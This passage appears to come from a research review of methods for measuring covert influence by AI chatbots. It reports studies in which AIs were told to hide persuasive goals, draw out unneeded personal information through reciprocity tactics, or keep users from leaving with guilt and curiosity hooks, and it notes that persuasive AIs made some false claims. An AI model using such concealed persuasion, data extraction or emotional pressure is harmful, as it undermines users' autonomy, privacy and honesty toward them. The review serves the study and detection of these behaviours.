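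In a study by Wu and colleagues, counting only flips would have missed nearly two-thirds of the movements towards the AI's position. The study had 304 people judge 24 claims each, half factual and half matters of opinion, before and after reading an AI's response. People flipped to the AI's side in 21.0 per cent of cases. In another 28.7 per cent they already agreed with the AI and came to agree more firmly, and in 9.0 per cent they still disagreed, but less firmly.

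The choice of score also changed one of the study's main conclusions. The AI's wording was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). Emphatic responses did not produce significantly more changes of side than hesitant ones, but they did produce larger shifts, 13.2 points against 10.6. Someone who counted only changes of side might have concluded that an emphatic tone was no more persuasive than a hesitant one. Emphatic responses may still have caused a few more changes of side, but a yes-or-no score discards information, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

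An average shift is also ambiguous. The voters in Lin and colleagues' study moved an average of about three points towards the AI's candidate, which could mean that everyone moved three points, or that six in every hundred moved 50 points and nobody else moved. Another reviewer asked for a separate analysis of those who had crossed 50, because a voter who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. It is probably best to report the average shift along with the full spread of changes, and to count flips only where people choose between two options.

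A signed shift, such as the one Wu and colleagues use, has another advantage over absolute change. If researchers randomly assign half the participants to an AI that favors one side and half to an AI that favors the other, the average signed shift equals the steering effect. This no longer holds if the AI always argues against a person's first answer, because any regression to the mean is then counted as part of the AI's effect.

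Participants in Wu and colleagues' study misunderstood which side the AI was on in 9.8 per cent of cases. While 19.3 per cent of responses moved away from the AI's actual position, 12.2 per cent moved away from the position participants thought it held. A study of hidden goals should therefore score belief change against the AI's actual instructions but also ask participants which side they thought it favoured, because researchers may otherwise mistake a misunderstanding for resistance.

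Direction (which side someone takes) is different from confidence (how sure they are). A rating of 70 could come from someone who is certain of a moderate view or unsure of a strong one. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4. The researchers told the model to strengthen the person's stated political view, weaken it, or talk about something other than politics. The conversations lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the model could raise it.

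This asymmetry may arise because people who were already confident had little room to become more so. Talking about politics may also lower confidence regardless of the AI's goal, by reminding people how complicated an issue is. A comparison with non-political conversation would include that effect, while calculating a steering effect from the strengthening and weakening groups would remove it. Still, a study that recorded only the direction of people's views could miss changes in their confidence. A customer who had firmly decided to keep her savings in the bank may be ready to let the adviser decide once she feels unsure, even if she still says she prefers the bank.

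### How much people think they changed

It would be easier to ask people how much an AI influenced them. Wu and colleagues had participants rate this from 0 to 100 after each claim. The average rating was 66.6 for factual claims, where beliefs shifted by 15.4 points, and 54.5 for opinions, where they shifted by 10.9. So on average, people reported more influence for the type of claim where their beliefs shifted more. But influence ratings and belief shifts are measured on different scales, so we can't tell from them whether people overestimated or underestimated the AI's influence. These participants also had unusually good information, because the slider showed their earlier answer while they chose the new one. Someone looking back over two weeks of conversations wouldn't have their earlier answer to compare against.

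*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a gap between perceived and measured influence in longer conversations. In the study, 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children with GPS. Some read a statement opposing their view. The others debated for at least 10 minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. In some debates, the model also had personal information about the participant, such as age, occupation and general opinions.

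People's opinions changed little. On a five-point scale, the average absolute change was 0.75 points among those who read a statement, 0.87 among those who talked with the standard chatbot and 0.93 among those who talked with the personalised one. Neither chatbot's effect differed significantly from the statement's. The chatbots' own stated positions moved further, by 1.19 and 1.48 points, which accounted for most of the narrowing between person and AI.

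Jiang and colleagues asked participants how similar their position and the AI's had been at the start and at the end, and concluded that people perceived much less narrowing than had occurred. However, the two measures used different scales. The measured gap closed by 1.77 points on a five-point scale with the standard chatbot, or about 44 per cent of the range. The perceived gap closed by 2.32 points on a nine-point scale, or about 29 per cent. People did seem to underestimate the narrowing, but by less than one would expect from the raw figures. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the researchers measured the AI's final position by asking the model, after the debate, for a rating that participants never saw.

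Jiang and colleagues describe this as a failure to perceive the AI's influence accurately. The result is mainly evidence that people failed to notice how far the AI had moved towards them, and it doesn't show that they underestimated changes in their own opinions. The mistake could still matter, because someone who doesn't notice a chatbot giving way may take its eventual agreement as independent support for what they already believed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that longer use could reinforce people's opinions in this way, but they did not test this.

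For covert influence, the more important gap is between how much an AI influenced someone and how much that person thinks it did. A customer who believes she reached her own conclusion has no reason to doubt the advice, look for a second opinion or complain. If concealment works, the people it works on best will report the least influence, so low self-reports don't rule out manipulation. A gap doesn't prove manipulation either, because someone who learns a true fact from an honest adviser and forgets where she heard it will also underestimate the adviser's influence.

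Researchers could measure the gap between perceived and actual change by asking people to recall their first rating. If a customer went from 40 to 55 but remembers starting at 50, she has noticed only five points of a 15-point change. Comparing perceived change between groups whose AIs had opposite goals, using the same subtraction as for measured change, then gives a perceived steering effect. If a hidden-goal AI has a steering effect of 10 points and people perceive only three, while an open advocate has an effect of five and people perceive four, concealment has probably made the influence harder to notice.

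Teng and colleagues used a much weaker test of awareness. Their participants rated the persuasive chatbot and a control chatbot as about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers inferred from this that people had not noticed the attempt to influence them. But someone can like a chatbot and still realise that it is meant to change their mind, and the control chatbot had discussed topics such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Asking participants what they thought each chatbot was meant to do would have been more informative.

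### How long the change lasts

Researchers usually express durability as the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later survey. In Lin and colleagues' study, an AI argued for either Harris or Trump in a conversation of about six minutes. About 34 per cent of the resulting three-point shift, or roughly one point, remained after 41 days. Experiments in Canada and Poland showed the same pattern with effects of different sizes. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai take this persistence as evidence against the suspicion that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential.

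*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that a similar share of the immediate effect, between 36 and 42 per cent, remained after one month. But the immediate effects were larger. GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points (41 per cent) more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, which implies that conversation had an immediate effect of about 10 points, of which about four remained. Researchers should report both the share and the size of the remaining effect, because similar shares can leave very different amounts of change.

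More surprisingly, Teng and colleagues reported an effect that grew over two weeks. Each participant spent five minutes discussing each of four immoral acts with the persuasive chatbot, and 47 of the 53 rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average immorality rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 immediately afterwards and 4.67 at follow-up. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81.

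The evidence for growth is weak. It rests on larger standardised effect sizes at follow-up, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant in either direction. Teng and colleagues also calculated an index of proportional change in the chatbot's intended direction, which rose from 0.087 to 0.158. A roughly comparable index for the control conversations rose from −0.020 to 0.030, so the chatbot's advantage grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

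Regression to the mean is a more serious difficulty. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at acts that people had rated above five but had not discussed with the persuasive chatbot. Those ratings held steady during the first session and then fell significantly by the follow-up, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers took this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed, so the chatbot's effect on leniency was probably shrinking. Randomizing which way the chatbot argued would have avoided the problem.

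*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, has the longest follow-up. Participants discussed free trade or legal kidney markets with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that used utilitarian, deontological (duty-based), emotional or narrative arguments. They reported their attitudes immediately and after one, seven and 18 weeks. All four kinds of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after one week. At seven weeks, only the narrative arguments still had an effect, but when all the arguments were combined, a change remained at 18 weeks.

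These last two findings can both be true, because combining the groups gives a larger sample, which can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one group. For the same reason, the thesis does not establish that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments. It also found no interaction involving argument type that affected persuasiveness.

### Whether lasting change is a sign of manipulation

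A lasting change in belief does not by itself show manipulation. A person who hears a fair argument can reconsider it later and change her mind back, so a belief that lasts after a short chat may have escaped her scrutiny. But it may also last because she reconsidered the argument and found it good.

The election study is a counterexample, because its participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025) and a third of the effect still lasted. A change can therefore persist even when people know the persuader's aim. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* reports that both this study and a British one published in Science attribute the AI's persuasive power more to an accumulation of fact-based claims than to psychological manipulation. Some of those claims were false, so the AI was not a fully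 honest advocate, and the false claims may account for part of what lasted.

Teng and colleagues' chatbot hid its goal, but it also gave people relevant reasons to consider, such as foreseeable harm or the pressure someone was under. If its effect lasted, the hidden goal, the reasons, or both could explain it. None of these studies randomly assigned people to a hidden or a declared goal and then compared how long the changes lasted.

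In the Waterloo thesis, people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their beliefs more, but accurate memory of the argument made no difference. Holding a belief after forgetting the reasons for it doesn't necessarily indicate manipulation, because people also forget the evidence for sound conclusions they reached through legitimate persuasion or their own research. Someone who compared mortgages carefully five years ago may still be right about which one was best without remembering the interest rates.

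Manipulation can also succeed without a lasting change in belief. The fund-selling AI's customer has to be enthusiastic only until she signs. A month later, a follow-up survey may find her rating back at 40, but the early-withdrawal charge still keeps her money in the fund. Similarly, a false rumour that a voter believes for only three days can still change her vote if she hears it on the eve of the election. Durability therefore measures how large the consequences of an influence may be, but only if researchers survey people when they have a decision to make. That might be the same afternoon for a purchase or years later for a pension.

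## Behaviour: donations, petitions and personal disclosures

The company behind the fund-selling AI earns its commission when the customer invests, regardless of what she would have said on a questionnaire. Researchers therefore also record what people do during or after a conversation with an AI, such as signing a petition, donating money, revealing personal information or staying in a conversation they had meant to end.

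### What an action costs

Behavioural measures can be ranked by how much they cost the participant.

| Measure | What the participant gives up | What it adds to a belief rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention, such as "I would sign" | Nothing | It concerns a particular act |
| Hypothetical allocation, such as dividing an imaginary sum between two funds | Nothing | It forces a choice, because more for one fund means less for the other |
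| Donation to an invented charity | Nothing in the end, though people who believe in the charity expect to lose the money | The choice feels real |
| Signature on a real petition | A name, an email address and some privacy | It commits the person to something outside the study |
| Donation of real money | Part of a payment | It puts a price on the commitment |

A donation to an invented charity measures real behaviour only if participants believe the charity exists. Those who suspect it doesn't are making a hypothetical choice, and researchers can't easily identify them. Using real money avoids this problem, but the money usually comes from a bonus the researchers have just provided, which people may give away more readily than their wages. Acts that require a real sacrifice are also rarer, so a study may need more participants to detect a change.

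Researchers who use several measures have to consider their order. Akbulut and colleagues asked people for their final belief, then a commitment in principle, then a commitment of money. Someone who has just signed a petition may donate to be consistent, so the donation is not independent evidence of the AI's influence. Giving different tasks to different people would avoid this.

### The political-action experiments

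Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured attitudes and several kinds of behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. About four in five then talked with an AI instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The others talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

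Everyone could then sign the petition on a separate website by entering their full name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the campaigning organisation and pressing a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

| Effect of the persuasive AI | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
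| Directed charity money to the campaigning organisation | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Gave from their own bonus | +8p (4.9 per cent of the bonus) | Not measured |
| Clicked to raise money, up to 100 times | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The clicking task measured effort, and each click earned the organisation 3p. Its result is the weakest of these, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

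In the second experiment, people chose where to send 25p set aside for charity. Helping the organisation cost them nothing, yet the AI had a smaller effect on this choice than on signing the petition, so cost alone does not explain the size of the effects. The likely reason is that the AI was instructed to obtain a signature, and any money for the organisation was a side effect. Researchers should therefore measure the specific act that the AI is trying to bring about, even if another act costs more.

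The control group received the same request to sign, so the request alone cannot explain the extra signatures. But the control conversations were about something else, so the differences include the effect of hearing about the cause at all. Using a no-goal AI that discussed the same petition as the control would have removed that effect. No AI argued against signing, so the data cannot be used to calculate a steering effect.

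### Attitudes as a stand-in for action

The persuasive AI also raised support for the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the versions of the AI that raised support most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined five language models with three kinds of instructions, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

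These correlations are imprecise because they compare so few versions of the AI. By calculation, the true value could be as high as 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second. The correlations also compare versions rather than individual people, so they do not show that a person's support for a petition is unrelated to whether she signs it.

Participants rated how much they had learned from 0 to 100. Where average self-rated learning was higher, attitudes changed more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. Learning correlated only weakly with signing, at −0.15 and −0.16.

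Instructing the model to provide facts about the issue also changed attitudes more than most other instructions did, but it didn't produce more signatures. In the first experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, while signatures rose by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points, respectively). In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A combined strategy that let the model choose among all the others increased them the most, by 23.7 points.

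Attitudes were a reasonable guide to whether the AI influenced behaviour at all, since both rose on average, but a poor guide to which version influenced it most. A developer who compared two fund advisers by how much they changed customers' ratings could release the one that sells more, believing it is safer.

Part of the explanation may be that the two outcomes changed in different people. In exploratory analyses, the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among those who had. A robustness check indicated that supporters having less room to rise on the attitude scale did not account for this difference.

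### Action without learning

If people act without having learned anything, the AI may have manipulated them, or it may have mobilised them by getting them to do something they already had reason to do. For example, a woman who has opposed facial recognition for years might sign a petition against it once an AI tells her the petition exists. She needs no new facts about the technology to do so, and the AI has not bypassed her reasoning.

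The number of signatures cannot distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion, because two of the strategies raised signing by similar amounts in very different ways. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 percentage points. This gives them no new reason to sign, but it can help them carry out a decision they endorse. Leading people through a series of increasingly specific commitments, so that signing seemed the only consistent thing to do, raised it by 20.6 points. That is closer to pressure, especially if someone agrees to the early steps without knowing where they lead.

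People's sense that they learned something doesn't prove that the persuasion was legitimate either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the claims that AI and human persuaders made in a separate set of experiments. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's sense of having learned a lot. A knowledge test would show whether people had learned anything true.

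Researchers could also compare each person's action with her views. Someone who supported the petition before the conversation and then signed it was probably mobilised. That is harder to say of someone who opposed it before and after the conversation but signed anyway. She may have signed to please the AI or end the conversation. A researcher could ask her a few days later whether she stands by the signature.

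### Donations of real money

In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, 1,528 of them had exchanged messages with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and 1,019 with one of 18 professional canvassers. Another 341 had talked with an AI about an unrelated, non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking with a person or an AI.

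The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

| Comparison | Difference in average donation | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI and unrelated conversation | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
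| Canvassers and unrelated conversation | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI and canvassers | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

The AI therefore raised donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. The share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave donated about 13p more. The 13p figure is less reliable because the AI also influenced who gave, so the groups of donors being compared were no longer random.

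This comparison shows how an AI would perform against the people a charity might otherwise hire. It does not show whether the AI relied on manipulation to outperform them, and typing speed may partly explain the result. In an earlier experiment on attitudes, an AI limited to messages of human length, written at human speed, did no better than elite debaters who had practised against it.

Participants' ratings of the conversations don't reliably show which tactics were used. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, although its instructions covered only one. The largest gap, 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100, was for helping people plan how to act. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The transcripts are therefore a better source for counting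 tactics.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. As with the sale of the fund, a fading effect may not matter once the transaction is complete.

### Personal information as an outcome

When an AI's hidden goal is to collect data, the behaviour to measure occurs in the conversation itself. A researcher can use the transcript to record each piece of personal information the user discloses, its type (such as health or income) and how intimate it is. Type alone is not enough, because "I work in a bank" and "I'm afraid the bank is about to dismiss me" both concern employment, but the second reveals much more.

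The researcher also has to decide whether the task required the information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which one participant asked a data-gathering chatbot for honeymoon advice. When the chatbot asked how the couple had met, the participant replied that they had been 16 at the time, that they planned to marry and travel with the family in August, and that the participant's mother had always been against the relationship. The month is useful for planning the trip, but the mother's disapproval isn't, and it is also a fact about someone who never agreed to talk with the chatbot.

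What a task requires depends on the task, since a financial adviser has good reason to ask about income and a travel adviser has less. Coders should make these judgements without knowing which AI the person talked with. The effect of the hidden goal is then

excess disclosure = unneeded items revealed to the data-gathering AI − unneeded items revealed to a no-goal AI

with both averaged over people who brought the same kind of task. If customers tell an ordinary fund adviser two things that it doesn't need to know, and tell a data-gathering one seven, the excess is five.

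### A trial of data-gathering chatbots

Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, one for each combination of three language models and four sets of instructions. Participants initially knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and they could talk about whatever they liked. The "benign" chatbots had ordinary instructions. The "direct" ones openly asked for personal information in every interaction. The "user-benefits" ones answered the person's request first and then asked. The "reciprocal" ones did the same and also offered empathy, shared short stories about other people's experiences and assured the person of confidentiality.

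A language model built to extract information then searched the transcripts for 103 types of personal data, and the researchers counted the items it found. On a sample of 60 conversations, it agreed closely with a human coder (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.82). The count is not weighted by intimacy, so an age counts as much as a diagnosis. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income.

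People revealed almost nothing to the benign chatbots and significantly more to all three data-gathering kinds. The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected similar amounts, and the reciprocal ones collected less than either. The claim in the paper's abstract that the social strategies were the most effective holds only if effectiveness also includes how little the reciprocal chatbots worried people and how truthful the answers were.

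Excluding false disclosures can change the count considerably. Zhan and colleagues compared what some participants had told the chatbots with the recruitment company's records. They confirmed that 40 people had given false information, of whom 33 had talked with a direct or user-benefits chatbot, four with a reciprocal one and three with a benign one. Suppose a direct chatbot obtains 10 items per person, four of them false, and a reciprocal one obtains seven, all true. The direct chatbot has the higher count, but it has obtained only six true items per person, one fewer than the reciprocal chatbot.

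Participants rated the reciprocal chatbots' questions as no less relevant or justified than the benign chatbots' questions, and they trusted the two kinds about equally, so their impressions did not reveal what the reciprocal chatbots were doing. But people expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with direct chatbots. A chatbot that first steers the conversation towards someone's feelings can make a question about their family seem relevant, so independent coders, rather than participants, should judge what the task required. This would have been difficult in this trial because people chose their own topics.

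The design also does not separate the effect of asking from the effect of asking persuasively. In 85 per cent of conversations, the benign chatbots rarely requested personal data, so much of the gap may exist because the other chatbots asked. A researcher could separate the two effects by recording the number of requests and the share that people answered. Zhan and colleagues did this for the user-benefits and reciprocal chatbots that ran on the largest model, and found that people answered 84 and 88 per cent of requests.

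They also gave 50 new participants a form that invited them to provide personal details in return for a more personalised chat. Only 24 per cent provided any, compared with more than 90 per cent of people who talked with those two chatbots. This suggests that conversation encourages disclosure, but the participants were not randomly assigned to the form, and it clearly offered the option to continue without giving details.

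Each person had only one conversation, so the trial cannot show how disclosure builds up over repeated use. Over two weeks, a reciprocal chatbot might overtake a direct one in how much people disclose, because people who feel interrogated may stop using the direct one. A study of several sessions would have to count new items separately from repeated ones, since a person who gives her age a second time reveals nothing new.

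### Staying after saying goodbye

Donations and disclosures don't show what a person wanted to do before the AI influenced her, whereas a goodbye shows that she intended to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured what happens when an AI companion, a chatbot that offers friendship or romance, tries to delay the user's departure.

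GPT-4o first played the user in 200 conversations on each of six companion apps and said goodbye after a short exchange. Five of the apps replied with an emotionally manipulative message in 37.4 per cent of cases, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving. The sixth, a wellness app, never did.

The researchers then had 1,161 people talk with their own companion chatbot for 15 minutes and choose a farewell message to send. The chatbot responded with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. People could leave at once or continue for up to 10 minutes, and the researchers recorded how long they stayed and how much they wrote. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies, imagined using the app and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

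| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100, separate sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
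| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

According to the abstract, manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. The size of the increase depends heavily on the measure. Based on the averages for the most effective reply, people sent nearly 16 times as many messages, stayed about six times as long and wrote about seven times as many words.

People did not always stay longer because they were enjoying themselves. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity helped explain the effect of the most successful reply, and that anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five replies. In three-quarters of a sample of conversations in which people had written back, they repeated that they wanted to leave, and many continued out of politeness. An app that recorded only time spent and messages sent would count an argument with the chatbot as engagement.

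People who read the replies rated all five as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But the reply that kept people longest, a promise of one more thing to say, did not increase people's intention to stop using the app. A company that tracked cancellations would therefore have no reason to drop that reply. However, the people who rated their intentions had only imagined using the app, so the two experiments cannot show whether those who stayed longest were also the least likely to quit the app.

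The goodbye was also less informative here than in ordinary use. The researchers told participants to send it when the required time was up, so some may not have wanted to leave. Outside the laboratory, the measure applies to only some conversations, because users said goodbye in 12 to 23 per cent of the real conversations the researchers examined.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested, with 1,160 people, whether the most successful reply worked better after a longer conversation. It worked about equally well after five minutes and after 15. This suggests that the effect of curiosity does not depend on a close relationship, but a 10-minute difference is little evidence of what happens over several weeks. A daily user may learn that the "one more thing" is never interesting, or she may become attached enough for appeals to guilt to start working. To find out, a researcher would have to record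 the delay after each goodbye and keep the companion's style of reply the same for each person throughout the study.

### Why behaviour needs the same comparison groups

Honest appeals also lead people to act. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6p, and an AI that gives accurate information about what a charity achieves may raise them by more. The 21.3p that Claude raised is therefore not a measure of manipulation.

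Researchers could calculate a steering effect for donations by having the AI seek donations for one charity from half the participants and for a rival charity from the rest. Each participant would then divide £1 among the two charities and themselves. The steering effect is half the difference between the two groups' average gifts to the first charity.

An open-advocate condition would show how much of the effect an honest fundraiser could have achieved, but a small difference would be hard to detect. Donations vary widely from person to person, and the results of Hackenburg and colleagues imply a standard deviation of roughly 40p. With that much variation, if an AI with a hidden goal raised gifts by 21p and an open, accurate one by 18p, a study would need about 5,600 people across these two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 3p difference.

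The same comparison is possible for the other behaviours. A data-gathering chatbot could tell the user that it is building a profile of her and who will receive it. When a user says goodbye, a companion chatbot could tell her that the company earns more when she stays, then ask whether she wants to continue. If people revealed much less or left much sooner under these conditions, the original result would have depended largely on what the AI concealed or on the pressure it applied.

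## Trust, closeness and dependence scales

When someone talks with an AI every day, her relationship with it can change as well as her opinions. Researchers measure this relationship with questionnaires about how much she trusts the AI, how close she feels to it and how hard it would be for her to stop using it. Scores can rise over time whether the AI is honest or manipulative.

### Four things that the scales measure

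Trust is expecting the AI to be right or to mean well. Closeness is feeling a bond with it. Reliance is acting on its advice, and dependence is difficulty doing without it. The fund-selling AI's customer might trust its arithmetic but doubt its motives, or rely on it every day without feeling close to it. Someone else might find it hard to do without a companion chatbot even though she never takes its advice.

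Several recent studies have repeated such questions over days or weeks. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a five-day trial at Google DeepMind. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran one that lasted four weeks. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) followed people for five weeks. Their questions include these:

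| Construct | Sample item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's ability | "How competent was the AI chatbot you interacted with?" | Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues |
| Closeness | Choose one of seven pairs of circles, labelled "Self" and "Other" (here the AI), that overlap to different degrees | Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues |
| Closeness | "I felt connected to the AI during our conversations" | Kirk and colleagues |
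| Reliance | "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" | Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues |
| Dependence | "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | Kirk and colleagues |
| Dependence | "I use AI as a primary source of mental health and emotional support" | *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* |

Validating a scale means checking that its items vary together as intended and that its scores agree with related measures and behaviour. Much of this work concerned people's relationships with other people or with machines other than chatbots. Arthur Aron and colleagues introduced the overlapping circles in 1992 to measure closeness between people, and Kirk and colleagues adapted their items from research on human relationships. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury designed their widely used trust questionnaire,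 published in 2000, for automated systems in general. One exception is a scale of problematic ChatGPT use, which its developers tested on ChatGPT users.

A scale that works for a spouse or an autopilot may not work for a chatbot. The questionnaire by Jian and colleagues has items on both how reliable a system is and how deceptive it is. Researchers studying manipulation should score these separately, because a manipulative adviser can be very good at its job. Combining them into one score makes sense if people who think a machine works well also tend to think it is honest.

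Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance has a similar problem because it averages an item about having used the AI's information or advice with one about wishing to talk to it between sessions. The second item is closer to dependence. The two items correlated at 0.69, but someone could miss the AI without following its advice.

### Harm in itself, or a route to later steering

One reason researchers measure these feelings is that they might be harmful in themselves. A person who cannot make a decision without a chatbot has lost some independence, even if the chatbot never tries to influence her. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of harm by randomly assigning 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations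 about personal problems over three weeks, and each week the researchers measured how much they preferred AI to people for personal advice.

The second reason is that trust or closeness might make people easier to steer later. A company could run an honest adviser for a month and introduce a sales goal only once customers had stopped checking its claims. Showing that this works requires evidence that trust increases the effect of later attempts to steer people, not just a correlation between trust and persuasion.

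Suppose that half of the customers are easygoing, rate their trust at 70 out of 100, and become 12 points more willing to invest. The other half are sceptical, rate their trust at 40, and become four points more willing. Trust and persuasion are strongly correlated here, but raising a sceptic's trust might not make her any more willing to invest, because her temperament could explain both her low trust and her small change. Persuasion can also raise trust, since someone who has come to agree with an adviser may decide that it is trustworthy.

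Random assignment of the AI does not solve this by itself. Researchers often use mediation analysis, which multiplies the AI's effect on trust by the association between trust and persuasion. If a warm AI raises trust by 10 points, and each point of trust is associated with 0.27 points of persuasion, the analysis attributes about 2.7 points of persuasion to trust. The true figure in this example could be zero, because participants were randomly assigned to an AI but not to a level of trust.

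A better experiment would randomly assign people to spend four sessions with an AI designed to earn either a lot of trust or less, with neither version promoting the fund. In the fifth session, everyone would use the same AI, randomly given one of two opposite hidden goals. If the steering effect were 12 points after the more trusted AI and eight after the other, the first four sessions would have added four points. Given the spread of answers that Shen and colleagues found, a study would need about 950 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

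Even this result would not prove that trust was responsible, because a warmer AI might also have improved people's mood or taught them to write longer replies. Researchers could strengthen the case by raising trust in two different ways, such as through warmth and through a record of correct answers, and checking whether the later steering effect rises with trust in both.

### Five days of personal advice

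Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested whether people feel closer to an AI and rely on it more when it knows more about them. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about their relationships, including topics such as setting boundaries and showing affection. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. The control chatbot kept no information between sessions, the memory chatbot received a summary of the earlier conversations, and the survey chatbot received a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The analysis covers 992 people who completed all five sessions.

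Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session on the seven-point scale of circles, or about 0.6 points from the first session to the last. That total works out to roughly a third of the standard deviation between people. Perceived competence and usefulness rose too. None of the three increases differed significantly between conditions, although participants in both personalised conditions clearly noticed the personalisation.

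The chatbots had no hidden goal, so rising closeness and perceived competence are not signs of steering. The trial had no group that answered the questions without talking to an AI, so it cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions five times. Ratings of the appropriateness of the chatbot's behaviour stayed flat, which is evidence against people simply giving higher answers to everything as the week went on.

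Contrary to expectation, people whose chatbot had memory or survey information said they were less willing to act on its advice after the first session than people in the control condition, by 0.34 and 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. The memory chatbot had nothing to remember at that stage and differed from the control only in its instructions, so the wording of those instructions may explain the gap. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every condition, and fastest in the survey condition.

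People's own ratings of disclosure and their transcripts gave different results. Participants in all three conditions rated their conversations as increasingly deep or intimate, with no difference between conditions. A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in their messages, and this count rose faster with the memory chatbot. It averaged 3.34 disclosures with the memory chatbot and 3.04 in the control condition, a difference that just missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, people told the memory chatbot slightly more without feeling that they had. The count doesn't measure intimacy, so it can't be used to tell whether they revealed anything more sensitive.

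After the last session, participants tried to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They expected 10 cents for each valid use and another $2 if every use was valid. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions. The researchers considered 10 of them plausible and 10 impossible. They defined over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions a participant copied into their list.

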